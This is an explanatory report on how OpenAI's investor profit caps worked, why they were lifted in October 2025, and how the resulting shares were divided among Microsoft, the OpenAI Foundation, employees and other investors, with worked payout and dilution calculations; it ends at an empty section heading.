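# Who gained when OpenAI's profit caps were lifted

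## OpenAI's profit caps and the 2025 exchange for ordinary shares

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. From 2019 it raised money from investors on the unusual condition that each could earn only up to a set limit, called the profit cap. Profit beyond the caps belonged to the charity. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI dropped the caps and exchanged the old rights for ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns. The company's valuation has more than doubled since then, to $1.25 trillion, so everyone who kept their shares, including the charity, is much richer on paper. That increase alone doesn't show how much of the wealth came from removing the caps.

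### The nonprofit and its capped investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. An American nonprofit of this kind has no owners. It may pay salaries and run a business, but it may not distribute profits, and its assets must serve its declared purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. The nonprofit still exists, but in October 2025 it changed its name from OpenAI Inc. to the OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation" or "the charity" in this report).

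The founders planned to run the laboratory on donations, but large AI models need enormous amounts of computing power, which soon cost more than donors would give. A nonprofit cannot sell shares to cover the difference, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control that could take investors' money and offer employees a financial stake. Microsoft became its main backer that year and, according to Fortune, supplied cloud computing in return for extensive rights over OpenAI's work.

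Investors and employees got capped units in the new company instead of ordinary shares. An ordinary share is a fraction of the company, however much the company turns out to be worth. A capped unit gave its holder a share of OpenAI's profits only until the payments reached a set total. For the first investors, that total was 100 times the money they put in, and OpenAI said at the time that it expected lower multiples for later ones. Someone who invested $1 million at the 100-times cap could collect up to $100 million, however long that took.

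Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that any profit above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. This residual claim had no upper limit, but under a payout order with several steps, the nonprofit would collect it only after the holders of capped units had received everything due to them. The nonprofit might therefore receive little or nothing if OpenAI was only a very good investment, but would collect most of the money if OpenAI became the most profitable company in history.

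OpenAI's leaders wanted caps because they took that last possibility seriously. Brockman wrote in 2019 that success would create orders of magnitude more value than any existing company, and that in that case "all but a fraction is returned to the world", according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist critical of the restructuring. Altman said that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that. The cap was a compromise between this worry and the need for capital. Investors could hope for a return that any venture fund would be very happy with, and the public, through the charity, would own everything above the cap.

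By 2025 Altman had changed his mind about the caps. The first restructuring plan, which became public in September 2024, would have ended both the nonprofit's control and the caps. The revised plan of May 2025 kept the nonprofit in control but still removed the caps. Altman said the capped structure had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but made less sense with many strong competitors. The argument has some logic. A single dominant company could earn so much that nearly all its profits would exceed the caps, whereas competition limits what any one company can earn, so a cap of 100 times may never be reached.

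Obsolete replies that investors had little reason to want the caps gone if the caps were never going to matter. It infers that investors had come to see a real chance of OpenAI reaching them. This seems right but incomplete, because OpenAI had another motive. It hoped to sell shares to the public one day, and a plain share is much easier to price and trade than a profit right with a ceiling.

### The exchange of 28 October 2025

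The exchange, which OpenAI calls a recapitalization, turned the for-profit arm into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Such a company seeks profit for its shareholders, but its directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, chose not to oppose the plan. Holders exchanged their capped units for ordinary shares. The charity exchanged its residual claim for ordinary shares and a warrant, which is a right to more shares later.

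| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group, October 2025 | Value at a $500 billion price |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27 percent | about $135 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | about 26 percent | about $130 billion |
| Employees and other investors | about 47 percent | about $235 billion (calculated) |

All these shares gain and lose value together. The charity used to receive nothing until others had reached their caps, and everything after that. It now owns about 26% of OpenAI, whatever the company is worth, before any dilution (the fall in a holder's percentage when the company issues new shares to others). The exchange therefore left the charity better off if OpenAI does moderately well and worse off if it does extremely well. Obsolete stresses that in the latter case, the new stake is worth dramatically less than the old claim.

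The percentages are financial stakes and have little to do with control. The Foundation appoints and removes OpenAI Group's directors through a separate Class N share, and it would keep that power even if it sold its whole 26 percent stake, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Bracy campaigned against the original plan and regards the arrangement as a matter for the securities regulator.

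The warrant is OpenAI's answer to the complaint about spectacular success. It entitles the Foundation to additional shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years, from $500 billion to over $5 trillion. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation would receive, which Transformer calls a conspicuous omission. The only early hint came from an unnamed participant in the negotiations, who told The Information, a technology news site, that the shares could be worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" at $5 trillion.

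A tax filing has since narrowed this down a little. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity on 31 December 2025, plus rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares. The 26 percent does not include those rights. They are presumably the warrant, and IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the same filing, uses the word for warrants.

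The rights come to 19 percent of the value of the Foundation's 26 percent stake, or roughly 5 percent of the company. If the company were worth $5 trillion, 5 percent would be worth $250 billion, which fits the unnamed participant's account. It is unclear whether $26.8 billion is the value of the shares themselves or of the right to receive them. If it is the value of the right, the number of shares must be larger, because a right that pays only after tenfold growth is worth less today than the shares behind it. So 5 percent looks like a low estimate, before dilution, though it is still far less than a claim on everything above the caps.

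### What OpenAI has been worth

OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange, so its valuations come from deals in which investors bought a small part of the company, and the price of that part implies a price for the whole. A post-money valuation includes the cash that the new investors have just put in and a pre-money valuation doesn't, which matters when the sums are this large.

OpenAI announced the two earlier valuations, $157 billion in October 2024 and $300 billion in March 2025, both post-money. The $500 billion valuation of October 2025 follows from the recapitalization. Fortune put Microsoft's 27 percent stake at around $135 billion, which implies a total of about $500 billion. For March 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a funding round at $730 billion pre-money. The round eventually raised $122 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises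 $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, bringing the post-money valuation to $852 billion.

In early November 2026, OpenAI closed the first $11 billion of a new round at its latest valuation, $1.25 trillion, according to a source familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said publicly that the current valuation is almost one and a half times that of March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). Her statement is consistent with the source's figure, since $1.25 trillion is 1.47 times the March valuation of $852 billion.

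The figure may be pre-money, meaning it excludes the cash raised in the round. In September OpenAI was seeking a pre-money valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). But for a round of at most $20 billion, including the new cash would change the total by less than 2 percent.

A bigger reservation is that few buyers have paid this price. The round was still open at the start of December. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its target from $30 billion and given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest. The $11 billion raised represents less than 1 percent of the company, so it is weak evidence of what the rest would sell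 for.

| Date | Valuation | Price basis | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | funding round, post-money | OpenAI's announcement |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | funding round, post-money | OpenAI's announcement |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | value of Microsoft's stake at the recapitalization | calculated from a press report |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | funding round, post-money | calculated from OpenAI's pre-money figure and a press report of the total raised |
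| November to December 2026 | $1.25 trillion | funding round, still open, possibly pre-money | unnamed sources, consistent with a public remark by the finance chief |

A holder's wealth grows more slowly than these totals. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the valuation rose by 70 percent, but $122 billion of the increase was cash from new investors. The existing shares rose by 46 percent, from $500 billion to about $730 billion. The new investors got about 14 percent of the company. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake shrank from 26 percent to about 22 percent. By the same method, a share from the October 2025 exchange is now worth about 2.1 times its value on that day, while the company's valuation is 2.5 times as high. These calculations leave out any shares that OpenAI issued outside the two rounds, for example to staff.

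### Three meanings of "gain"

A hypothetical investor put $1 million into OpenAI's for-profit arm in its early days, with a cap of 100 times, so the old rules would have paid her at most $100 million. Her stake was worth $60 million by the time of the recapitalization and $300 million some time later.

*Growth since the investment* is the figure most people have in mind when they hear that somebody made a fortune on OpenAI. At the recapitalization it is $59 million, the $60 million stake minus the $1 million she paid. This gain came from OpenAI becoming more valuable, not from the end of the caps, since the old rules already allowed her to receive the full amount.

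*The change in her claim at the recapitalization* is the value of the shares she received minus the value of the unit she gave up. Her new shares are worth $60 million. Her old unit must have been worth somewhat less, because it offered the same prospects up to $100 million and nothing beyond. If a careful buyer would have paid $55 million for it, the exchange made her $5 million richer. The change could also be negative if she had to accept a smaller share of the company in return for removing the cap. This amount is hard to estimate for the real holders because Altman had announced in May 2025 that the caps would go, so anyone who bought into OpenAI that autumn was probably already paying for their removal.

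*The cap-lifting gain* is the part of her wealth that she could never have received under the old rules. If her stake is worth $60 million, the gain is zero because she is still below her limit. If her stake is worth $300 million, the gain is $200 million.

| | Stake worth $60 million | Stake worth $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Growth since the investment | $59 million | $299 million |
| Part that the old cap allowed | $59 million | $99 million |
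| Cap-lifting gain | $0 | $200 million |

Under the old structure, that $200 million would have been due to the charity after the other capped holders had received their full amounts. But the charity also received shares in the exchange, and they rose fivefold along with hers, so it is not necessarily $200 million poorer. Its loss is everything it would have collected above all the caps, minus the value of those shares and the warrant.

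The table also counts the value of unsold shares as money already received. The caps limited actual payments out of profits, and OpenAI has been far from making any. At the time of the recapitalization, it projected that it would burn through $115 billion of cash by 2029. Today's share price is a guess about profits that may arrive much later. Until the investor sells, she can still lose what she gained from the lifting of the cap. If her stake fell from $300 million to $90 million, she would still have 90 times her money, but that would be under the cap, so lifting it would have gained her nothing.

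The gain also depends on when a holder invested. Someone who bought in at the $157 billion valuation of October 2024 with a 100-times cap would have reached the cap only once OpenAI was worth $15.7 trillion, or more after dilution. At today's valuation of $1.25 trillion, that holder's stake is worth at most eight times the original investment. Any gains from lifting the caps at today's valuation must therefore belong to holders who invested early, when OpenAI's valuation was low, or whose caps were much lower than 100 times.

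## How profits were to be paid out under the caps

The contracts behind the capped units were private. Most of what the public knows about them comes from documents that Fortune (2023) obtained in January 2023. Microsoft was then about to invest $10 billion, and venture capital firms were buying units from OpenAI's employees in a tender offer (an organised sale of existing holdings). Court papers from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft have since added some of the missing details.

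### The payout order

Put together, these sources give the following sequence.

1. The "first close partners" recover the money they put in.
2. Microsoft receives 75 percent of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft receives 49 percent of profits until it reaches a cap of $92 billion. Other investors and employees together receive another 49 percent until they reach a cap of about $150 billion. The charity receives 2 percent.
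4. The charity receives everything else.

Fortune could not determine who the first close partners were. They may have been OpenAI's early investors (Khosla Ventures and the foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman) or a later group. If they were the early investors, they had contributed a relatively small sum. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85 percent of all the money the partners had contributed. That leaves about $180 million for everyone else (calculated).

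The evidence for the 75 percent stage comes from Fortune's documents. A source quoted in *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) said Microsoft would get nearly half of the returns and did not mention a larger share at the start. The documents are probably more reliable, since someone summarising a complicated deal could easily leave out its first stage. It is also unclear who would have received the other 25 percent during this stage, though employees and other investors seem most likely.

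Repayment looked very distant at that point. For Microsoft to recover $13 billion from 75 percent of profits, OpenAI would have had to pay out $17.3 billion (calculated). OpenAI projected a loss of more than $508 million for 2022 and hoped for revenue of $1 billion in 2024. Even if revenue had stayed at that level and all of it had been profit, repaying Microsoft would have taken about 17 years.

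The two 49 percent shares come from Kahn (2023), *The inside story of ChatGPT*, a longer Fortune article that drew on the documents two weeks later. The charity's 2 percent comes from a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted at length in Heath (2026), *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. That figure is easy to believe, even though lawyers for one side choose their facts, because it brings the shares to exactly 100 percent. The usual description, in which the charity gets nothing until everyone else has reached a cap, is therefore slightly too harsh, since the charity would have received a little money earlier.

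A bigger uncertainty is what would have happened when one group reached its cap before the other. Microsoft had the same share of profit as the investors and a lower cap, so it would have reached its cap first. Kahn writes that the shares of Microsoft and the investors revert to the charity once they hit their caps, which could mean that Microsoft's 49 percent goes to the charity immediately. According to the court filing, however, the charity receives just 2 percent at least until all outside investors have had their full returns, so Microsoft's share would go to the other holders first. If profits are large enough, the charity ends up with the same amount under both readings, but it might wait much longer under the second.

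Microsoft was to be among the first paid, which made the other units less valuable. When OpenAI was raising money in autumn 2024, some investors privately hoped that Microsoft would give up its right to such a large share of future profits, The Information reported. Microsoft could veto any change to that right, and its executives didn't want to change it, according to someone briefed on the talks.

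### The caps of each group

Only the first round of investors had the 100-times cap. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later partner, as the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* points out, quoting OpenAI's 2019 announcement. By 2021 Altman was saying the cap was in "single digits".

Microsoft's cap fits this description. Musk's lawyers list a multiple for each of Microsoft's three investments, and the resulting amounts add up to exactly the $92 billion in Fortune's documents.

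| Microsoft's investment | Cap as a multiple | Cap in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, 2019 | 20 times | $20 billion |
| $2 billion, 2021 | 6 times | $12 billion |
| $10 billion, 2023 | 6 times | $60 billion |
| $13 billion in total | 7.1 times on average (calculated) | $92 billion |

Microsoft's planning papers contain the same total. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that the figure came up in court in May 2026, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was testifying. This is the best supported of the known caps, because press documents, a legal filing and Microsoft's papers all give the same figure.

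The calculations below treat $92 billion as the most Microsoft could ever receive before any increase in the cap, including the $13 billion it first recovered. This is because a return capped at 20 times a $1 billion investment most naturally means $20 billion in all, including the original $1 billion. However, Kahn calls the $92 billion a profit, which would bring the total to $105 billion, so it remains unclear whether the $13 billion is included.

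Microsoft's first cap was 20 times its investment, not the publicly announced 100 times, although it invested in the same year. According to the filing, OpenAI left Microsoft's cap out of its public announcement at Microsoft's request. Anyone who knew only the public figure could easily have concluded that Microsoft might collect $100 billion on its first investment alone.

It is less clear who the $150 billion cap covered. Fortune's first article applies it to the venture firms that took part in the 2023 tender offer, while Kahn's applies it to the other venture investors and OpenAI's employees together. Kahn's version makes more sense, because the firms in the tender offer were buying units that employees already held. The sale transferred existing claims without creating new ones, so a single cap could cover both groups. It is unknown how much of the cap belonged to any one venture firm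 or employee.

Microsoft's cap and the $150 billion add up to $242 billion. Musk's lawyers put the total returns due to all outside investors at $261 billion, and Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate of a total of about $272 billion.

The first-round investors may explain most of the gap between $242 billion and $261 billion. If the partners other than Microsoft had put in about $0.18 billion by 2019, and all of it carried the 100-times cap, they could have received about $18 billion (calculated), close to the $19 billion gap. This may be a coincidence, since Kahn's wording seems to include every investor other than Microsoft in the $150 billion. The three totals are still close enough to show that the charity's large payments would have begun after OpenAI had paid out roughly a quarter of a trillion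 dollars.

### An example with $400 billion of profit

Suppose OpenAI eventually paid out $400 billion in profit, an arbitrary amount large enough to reach every step. The table uses the caps of January 2023 and counts repaid principal towards them. It assumes that the first close partners were the small early investors, and that other investors and employees received the unexplained 25 percent, plus Microsoft's share once Microsoft reached its cap.

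| Stage (all amounts calculated, in billions) | Paid out | Microsoft | Other investors and employees | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First close partners recover their money | $0.2 | $0 | $0.2 | $0 |
| Microsoft recovers its money | $17.3 | $13 | $4.3 | $0 |
| Microsoft and the others take 49 percent each | $161.2 | $79 | $79 | $3.2 |
| The others continue to their cap | $67.8 | $0 | $66.5 | $1.4 |
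| Everything else | $153.4 | $0 | $0 | $153.4 |
| Total (rounded) | $400 | $92 | $150 | $158 |

The charity would have received about 40 percent of the money, nearly all of it at the end. If OpenAI had paid out only $100 billion, Microsoft would have received $53 billion, the other holders $45 billion and the charity less than $2 billion. If it had paid out $1 trillion, the charity would have received $758 billion.

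The unresolved question about Microsoft's share matters most between these extremes. With $250 billion of profit, the charity would receive $8 billion if Microsoft's share passed to the other holders and about $40 billion if it went directly to the charity. Above roughly $315 billion, the charity receives the same amount either way. Using the $261 billion total from the court filing would lower the charity's part of the $400 billion from $158 billion to $139 billion.

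### The 20 percent yearly increase

All these figures assume that the caps stayed at their 2023 levels, but Microsoft's cap was set to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. GeekWire reports that the increase appeared in a footnote to a January 2023 memo about the investment from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to the board. Its reporter was following the court's audio stream when Musk's lawyer took Nadella through the memo. The Next Web also describes the increase.

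One increase would have raised Microsoft's total cap from $92 billion to $110 billion, and four would have raised it to $191 billion by 2028 if the first came in 2025 (calculated). These figures assume that the increases compounded and applied to all three investments. The wording of the legal filing also allows a narrower reading, in which only the $60 billion cap on the 2023 investment grew. The total after four increases would then have been $156 billion. In GeekWire's account of the testimony, the return roughly doubles within four years, which fits the wider reading better.

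An increase of this kind can make a cap meaningless if payouts come late enough. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, and investors measure the difference with a discount rate, the yearly return they could expect on other investments of similar risk. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $92 billion received in ten years is worth about $35 billion now. If the $92 billion grows by 20 percent a year, it becomes $570 billion, which is worth about $220 billion now. At a discount rate of exactly 20 percent, the growth and the discount cancel out, so the cap's present value stays the same however late the payout comes.

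A simplified example shows how this affects the charity. Suppose OpenAI has $300 billion ready to pay out and its caps total $242 billion. It keeps the $300 billion in the business instead, where the money earns 10 percent a year, while all the caps rise by 20 percent.

| Years of delay | Money available | Total caps | Left for the charity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 billion | $242 billion | $58 billion |
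| 1 | $330 billion | $290 billion | $40 billion |
| 2 | $363 billion | $348 billion | $15 billion |
| 3 | $399 billion | $418 billion | nothing |

The table leaves out the charity's 2 percent. After three years there is a third more money, but the caps no longer limit anyone's payout, so the charity loses everything it would have received above them. Each year of delay lets the holders claim more of the same business.

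Long delays were quite likely. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a company through which employees held units, warns on its first page that the company "may never make a profit". It adds that OpenAI may put all its cash flow into research and development without any obligation to the holders. The clause made sense for a laboratory with a charitable mission, since it stopped investors from demanding dividends at the expense of research. But combined with a rising cap, it could work against the charity.

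Microsoft had some influence over the timing too. GeekWire found that an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed distributions to partners among the major decisions that required Microsoft's approval. If that right still covered distributions after 2023, Microsoft could have held out for a higher cap, though it would also have had to wait for its money.

OpenAI's cash forecasts made an early payout unlikely. If it had begun paying out in 2030, after the years in which it expected to burn cash, Microsoft's cap would have risen six times, to about $275 billion. Microsoft's share of payouts was 49 percent, so OpenAI would have had to pay out about $550 billion in total for Microsoft to reach that cap (calculated).

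All this depends on the cap growing faster than the money it limits, and recently the opposite has been true. OpenAI's valuation rose by 150 percent between October 2025 and November 2026, while a single increase would have raised the cap by 20 percent. At that pace the cap would have become tighter even with the increases. But no company grows like that for long, and there is no sign that the increases had an end date. Twenty of them would have raised Microsoft's cap to $3.5 trillion.

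The increase may have applied only to Microsoft. The testimony and the legal filing concern only Microsoft's cap. The forum post on the profit cap cites two 2023 press reports, in The Information and The Economist, that treated the increase as a general rule. The Economist connected it with the 100-times cap, which never applied to Microsoft. That makes a general rule plausible, but the magazine may have combined a publicly known multiple with a clause from Microsoft's contract. OpenAI had not confirmed the change when the post appeared. The increase is therefore well supported for Microsoft and probable for other investors. Whether it applied to employees is unknown.

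How much the charity receives depends heavily on which caps rise, if any. In the example with $400 billion of profit, it receives $158 billion if no cap rises, $59 billion after four increases to Microsoft's cap alone, and about $8 billion, all from the 2 percent share, after four increases to every cap (calculated).

### How binding the caps were meant to be

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, thought the caps were very generous. On 14 July 2019, days before Microsoft announced its first investment, she emailed Nadella and other executives that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The email is one of the court documents that GeekWire read.

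Hood did not name the amount, but she was probably thinking of the $20 billion cap on Microsoft's first investment. According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott told Nadella in November 2018, after a dinner with Altman, that returns would be "capped at $500B". Heath presents this as the limit on Microsoft's $1 billion investment, but the filing gives the limit as 20 times that amount. Hood's comparison also fits $20 billion better. Only a handful of companies in the world were worth $500 billion in 2019, so a cap that size would have exceeded the value of far more than 90 percent of companies.

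Her remark is good evidence of how an experienced buyer saw the terms. To reach a cap of $20 billion on 49 percent of profits, or anything like it, OpenAI would have had to become one of the most profitable start-ups ever, and in 2019 it had hardly any revenue. Microsoft gave up very little by accepting a cap that high, because it would not reduce an investor's return in any ordinary outcome, including a very good one.

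Microsoft gave up even less because the cap applied only to its share of OpenAI's profits. The cap did not limit what Microsoft could earn by selling OpenAI computing power through Azure, its cloud computing business. Hood expected that, if OpenAI succeeded, this revenue would be far larger than any capped return.

OpenAI had designed the caps for extraordinary success and they would have taken effect in that case, so they were not a sham. Hood could reasonably call them unconstraining because she was judging them by the returns companies normally make. Whether they were altruistic depends on how likely such success was, and in 2019 a promise to share the profits of AGI cost investors little.

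The caps came within reach much sooner than Hood's email suggests. When OpenAI removed them in October 2025, it valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, more than Microsoft's cap even after one 20 percent increase.

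## How the new shares were divided

The old contracts set out who would receive each dollar of profit, but not what percentage of the company each holder should own. The negotiators had to settle the percentages, which took about a year.

### Why no formula gave the answer

In a hypothetical company with only two claims on its profit, an investor receives everything until she has collected $100 billion, and a charity receives the rest.

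| Total paid out | Investor receives | Charity receives | Investor's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | $80 billion | nothing | 100 percent |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 50 percent |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $900 billion | 10 percent |

Suppose they want to exchange their claims for ordinary shares. If the investor takes 50 percent, she gets the same amount as under her old claim only if the company pays out $200 billion in total. If it pays out $80 billion, she gets $40 billion instead of the $80 billion she would have got under her old claim. If it pays out $1 trillion, she gets $500 billion instead of $100 billion. Any other percentage would also match her old claim at only one total, but a different one.

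Even an agreed valuation would not settle how to divide the shares. Suppose both sides expect the company to pay out $200 billion on average. If that amount is certain, the investor collects her $100 billion cap, so her claim is worth half the company. But if the company is equally likely to pay out $50 billion or $350 billion, she collects either $50 billion or $100 billion. Her claim is then worth $75 billion on average, or 37.5 percent of the company, and the charity's is worth 62.5 percent. Greater uncertainty favours the charity, because a very large success can't raise the investor's payout above the cap, while a failure can reduce it.

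The percentages therefore depended on forecasts that nobody could check. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original restructuring plan, a proposal earlier in the talks would reportedly have given the charity a stake worth $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent depending on the valuation. The charity's final stake was 26 percent.

The contracts may have contained some conversion terms. A federal judge's January 2026 order in Musk's lawsuit, published by FindLaw as *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*, calls Microsoft's 2019 stake a "convertible" interest. The order gives no conversion rate, and the contracts probably didn't contain a usable one, since OpenAI and Microsoft needed investment banks to work out Microsoft's percentage.

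### Microsoft's approval right

Microsoft could block the whole exchange. GeekWire found that the 2019 partnership agreement required a majority of the limited partners (the outside investors) to approve major decisions, with votes weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. Lopatto, who covered the trial, puts it at more than 90 percent of the initial investments. Either figure gave Microsoft a majority, so the other limited partners could not outvote it.

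Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that Microsoft's veto right covered OpenAI's change to a public benefit corporation. He also stressed that Microsoft had no seat or vote on OpenAI's board.

The right gave Microsoft a strong position. If the talks failed, it would keep its capped units, so it had no reason to accept shares it considered less valuable. OpenAI had more to lose, because SoftBank could withhold promised money if the exchange did not happen by the end of 2025.

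The charity's claim also had outside protection, because the two state attorneys general had to approve the exchange, as The Information pointed out beforehand. Employees and the smaller investors had no comparable veto, though OpenAI had a strong reason to keep its staff.

### The two banks' valuations

OpenAI and Microsoft each hired a bank in October 2024 to help decide what percentage of OpenAI Microsoft should receive for its investments of about $13.75 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2024). That total is the commonly reported $13 billion plus $750 million that Microsoft added in late 2024.

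Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion, about twice the top of that range. GeekWire took these figures from court filings and doesn't say when the banks produced them. Some of the difference may be due to timing, because investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, within Morgan Stanley's range, and at $300 billion in March 2025, closer to Goldman's figure.

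Still, each valuation suited the bank's client. A capped holder can claim a larger percentage of the company if the company is worth less, because the cap then reduces the holder's payout little or not at all. The table below shows this by applying the old payout order to each valuation, as if OpenAI had paid out its entire value at once.

| Valuation | Microsoft | Other investors and employees | Charity |
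|---|---|---|---|
| $122 billion (Morgan Stanley, low) | 53 percent | 46 percent | 2 percent |
| $177 billion (Morgan Stanley, high) | 51 percent | 47 percent | 2 percent |
| $353 billion (Goldman Sachs) | 29 percent | 42 percent | 28 percent |
| $500 billion (price at closing) | 21 percent | 30 percent | 49 percent |

These percentages are calculated and rounded, using a cap of $104 billion for Microsoft and the 2023 cap of $150 billion for everyone else. The Microsoft figure follows the FindLaw order, which applies the 20 percent yearly increase only to the $60 billion cap on the 2023 investment, starting in January 2025. Together the caps come to $254 billion, which fits testimony by OpenAI's representative, cited in the order, that profits "north of $250 billion" had to come before the nonprofit's residual.

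Microsoft could argue for about half of OpenAI using Morgan Stanley's valuations, but for less than a third using Goldman's. It lost nothing by arguing that OpenAI was worth little, because the valuation was used only to set the size of its stake. Microsoft would still benefit in full if OpenAI turned out to be worth far more.

The table leaves out two things that have opposite effects on the value of a capped claim. OpenAI's value in 2025 was an average over very different possible futures, and the two-holder example shows that such uncertainty makes a capped claim worth less. But any payouts were years away, and part of Microsoft's cap would keep growing until then, so Microsoft could argue that the cap would matter less than the table suggests, even at a high valuation.

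The table shows why Microsoft's right to 49 percent of profits, which ended at the cap, did not become 49 percent of the shares. Siegler, in *OpenAI Gets Their Cake and Microsoft Gets Their Stake*, adds that Microsoft might not have wanted to own about half of the world's most important AI company, since that would attract regulators' attention. A year before the exchange, Siegler had guessed that Microsoft would get about 33 percent.

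### From 32.5 percent to 27 percent

On 11 September 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a nonbinding memorandum that set Microsoft's stake at 32.5 percent and gave them 45 days to agree on final terms. The same day, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would receive at least $100 billion in equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) described the negotiations with Microsoft as "painful". The exchange closed 47 days after the memorandum was signed.

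Microsoft's stake was about 27 percent including the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds and 32.5 percent excluding it, according to the two companies' joint statement. Microsoft had not given up any shares.

The size of the drop can be checked against two funding rounds. The 2025 round, led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, was to bring in $40 billion at a post-money valuation of $300 billion, or 13.3 percent of the company. That alone would have reduced a 32.5 percent stake to 28.2 percent. Investors from the October 2024 round held about another 4 percent, and including them reduces the stake to 27.0 percent (calculated).

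If the same rounds diluted the charity equally, its 26 percent stake was about 31 percent before them, which leaves about 36 percent for employees and the earlier investors combined. Microsoft, the charity and that combined group therefore each held roughly a third of OpenAI before the rounds, with Microsoft slightly ahead of the charity (calculated).

The actual split is much closer to the Goldman row than to either Morgan Stanley row. Compared with the Goldman row, Microsoft and the charity each did about three percentage points better, and the other holders did about six points worse. That would make sense, since the other holders had no veto, but the calculation is too rough to prove that this is what happened.

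Both banks' figures were out of date when the companies signed the memorandum. SoftBank was already buying existing holdings at a $500 billion valuation, according to a September post that Siegler reprints. At that price, the old payout order would have justified a stake of only about 21 percent for Microsoft. In his deposition, Altman accepted $500 billion as the "willing buyer-willing seller market price". But that price probably already reflected an expectation that the caps would end.

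Microsoft's 27 percent stake was also only one part of the deal. For example, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. A company that gains elsewhere can accept a smaller stake, so the 27 percent reflected more than the value of Microsoft's capped units.

### The other 47 percent

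OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of the 47 percent that went to employees and other investors, but two web posts offer one. Ahmad (2025) lists a projected split from September 2025, and Aigazine lists one from around the closing.

| Holder | Projected, September 2025 | Around closing, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 25 percent | 26 percent |
| Investors in the 2025 round | 13 percent | 15 percent |
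| Investors in the 2024 round | 4 percent | 4 percent |
| Former shareholders of io | 2 percent | not listed |
| OpenAI's first investors | 1 percent | 1 percent |

Io is the designer Jony Ive's hardware start-up. The second list may have included Io's 2 percent in the 2025 investors' share, which would explain why that share rose from 13 to 15 percent.

Both sources are weak. Ahmad's post carries a notice that its maker used generative AI tools, and Aigazine still describes OpenAI as a capped-profit company, although the exchange ended the profit caps. The figures for the two funding rounds are still believable, because they match the amounts investors paid and account for the fall in Microsoft's stake. The employees' 25 or 26 percent can't be checked in this way.

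### Dilution since the exchange

The $122 billion round of March 2026 and the first $11 billion of the current round have reduced everyone's percentage since the exchange. The remaining $9 billion would buy another 0.7 percent. If none of the earlier holders bought new shares, the percentages changed as follows.

| Holder | October 2025 | After the March 2026 round | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
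| Microsoft | 27 percent | 23.1 percent | 22.9 percent |
| Foundation | 26 percent | 22.3 percent | 22.1 percent |
| Employees and other investors at the exchange | 47 percent | 40.3 percent | 39.9 percent |
| Buyers of new shares since then | none | 14.3 percent | 15.1 percent |

The last two columns are calculated and leave out shares that OpenAI issued to staff or in acquisitions. Microsoft's real percentage is probably a little higher, because Deutscher lists it as a participant in the March round. Each $1 billion it invested in that round would have added about 0.12 percentage points.

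### The shareholder table of April 2026

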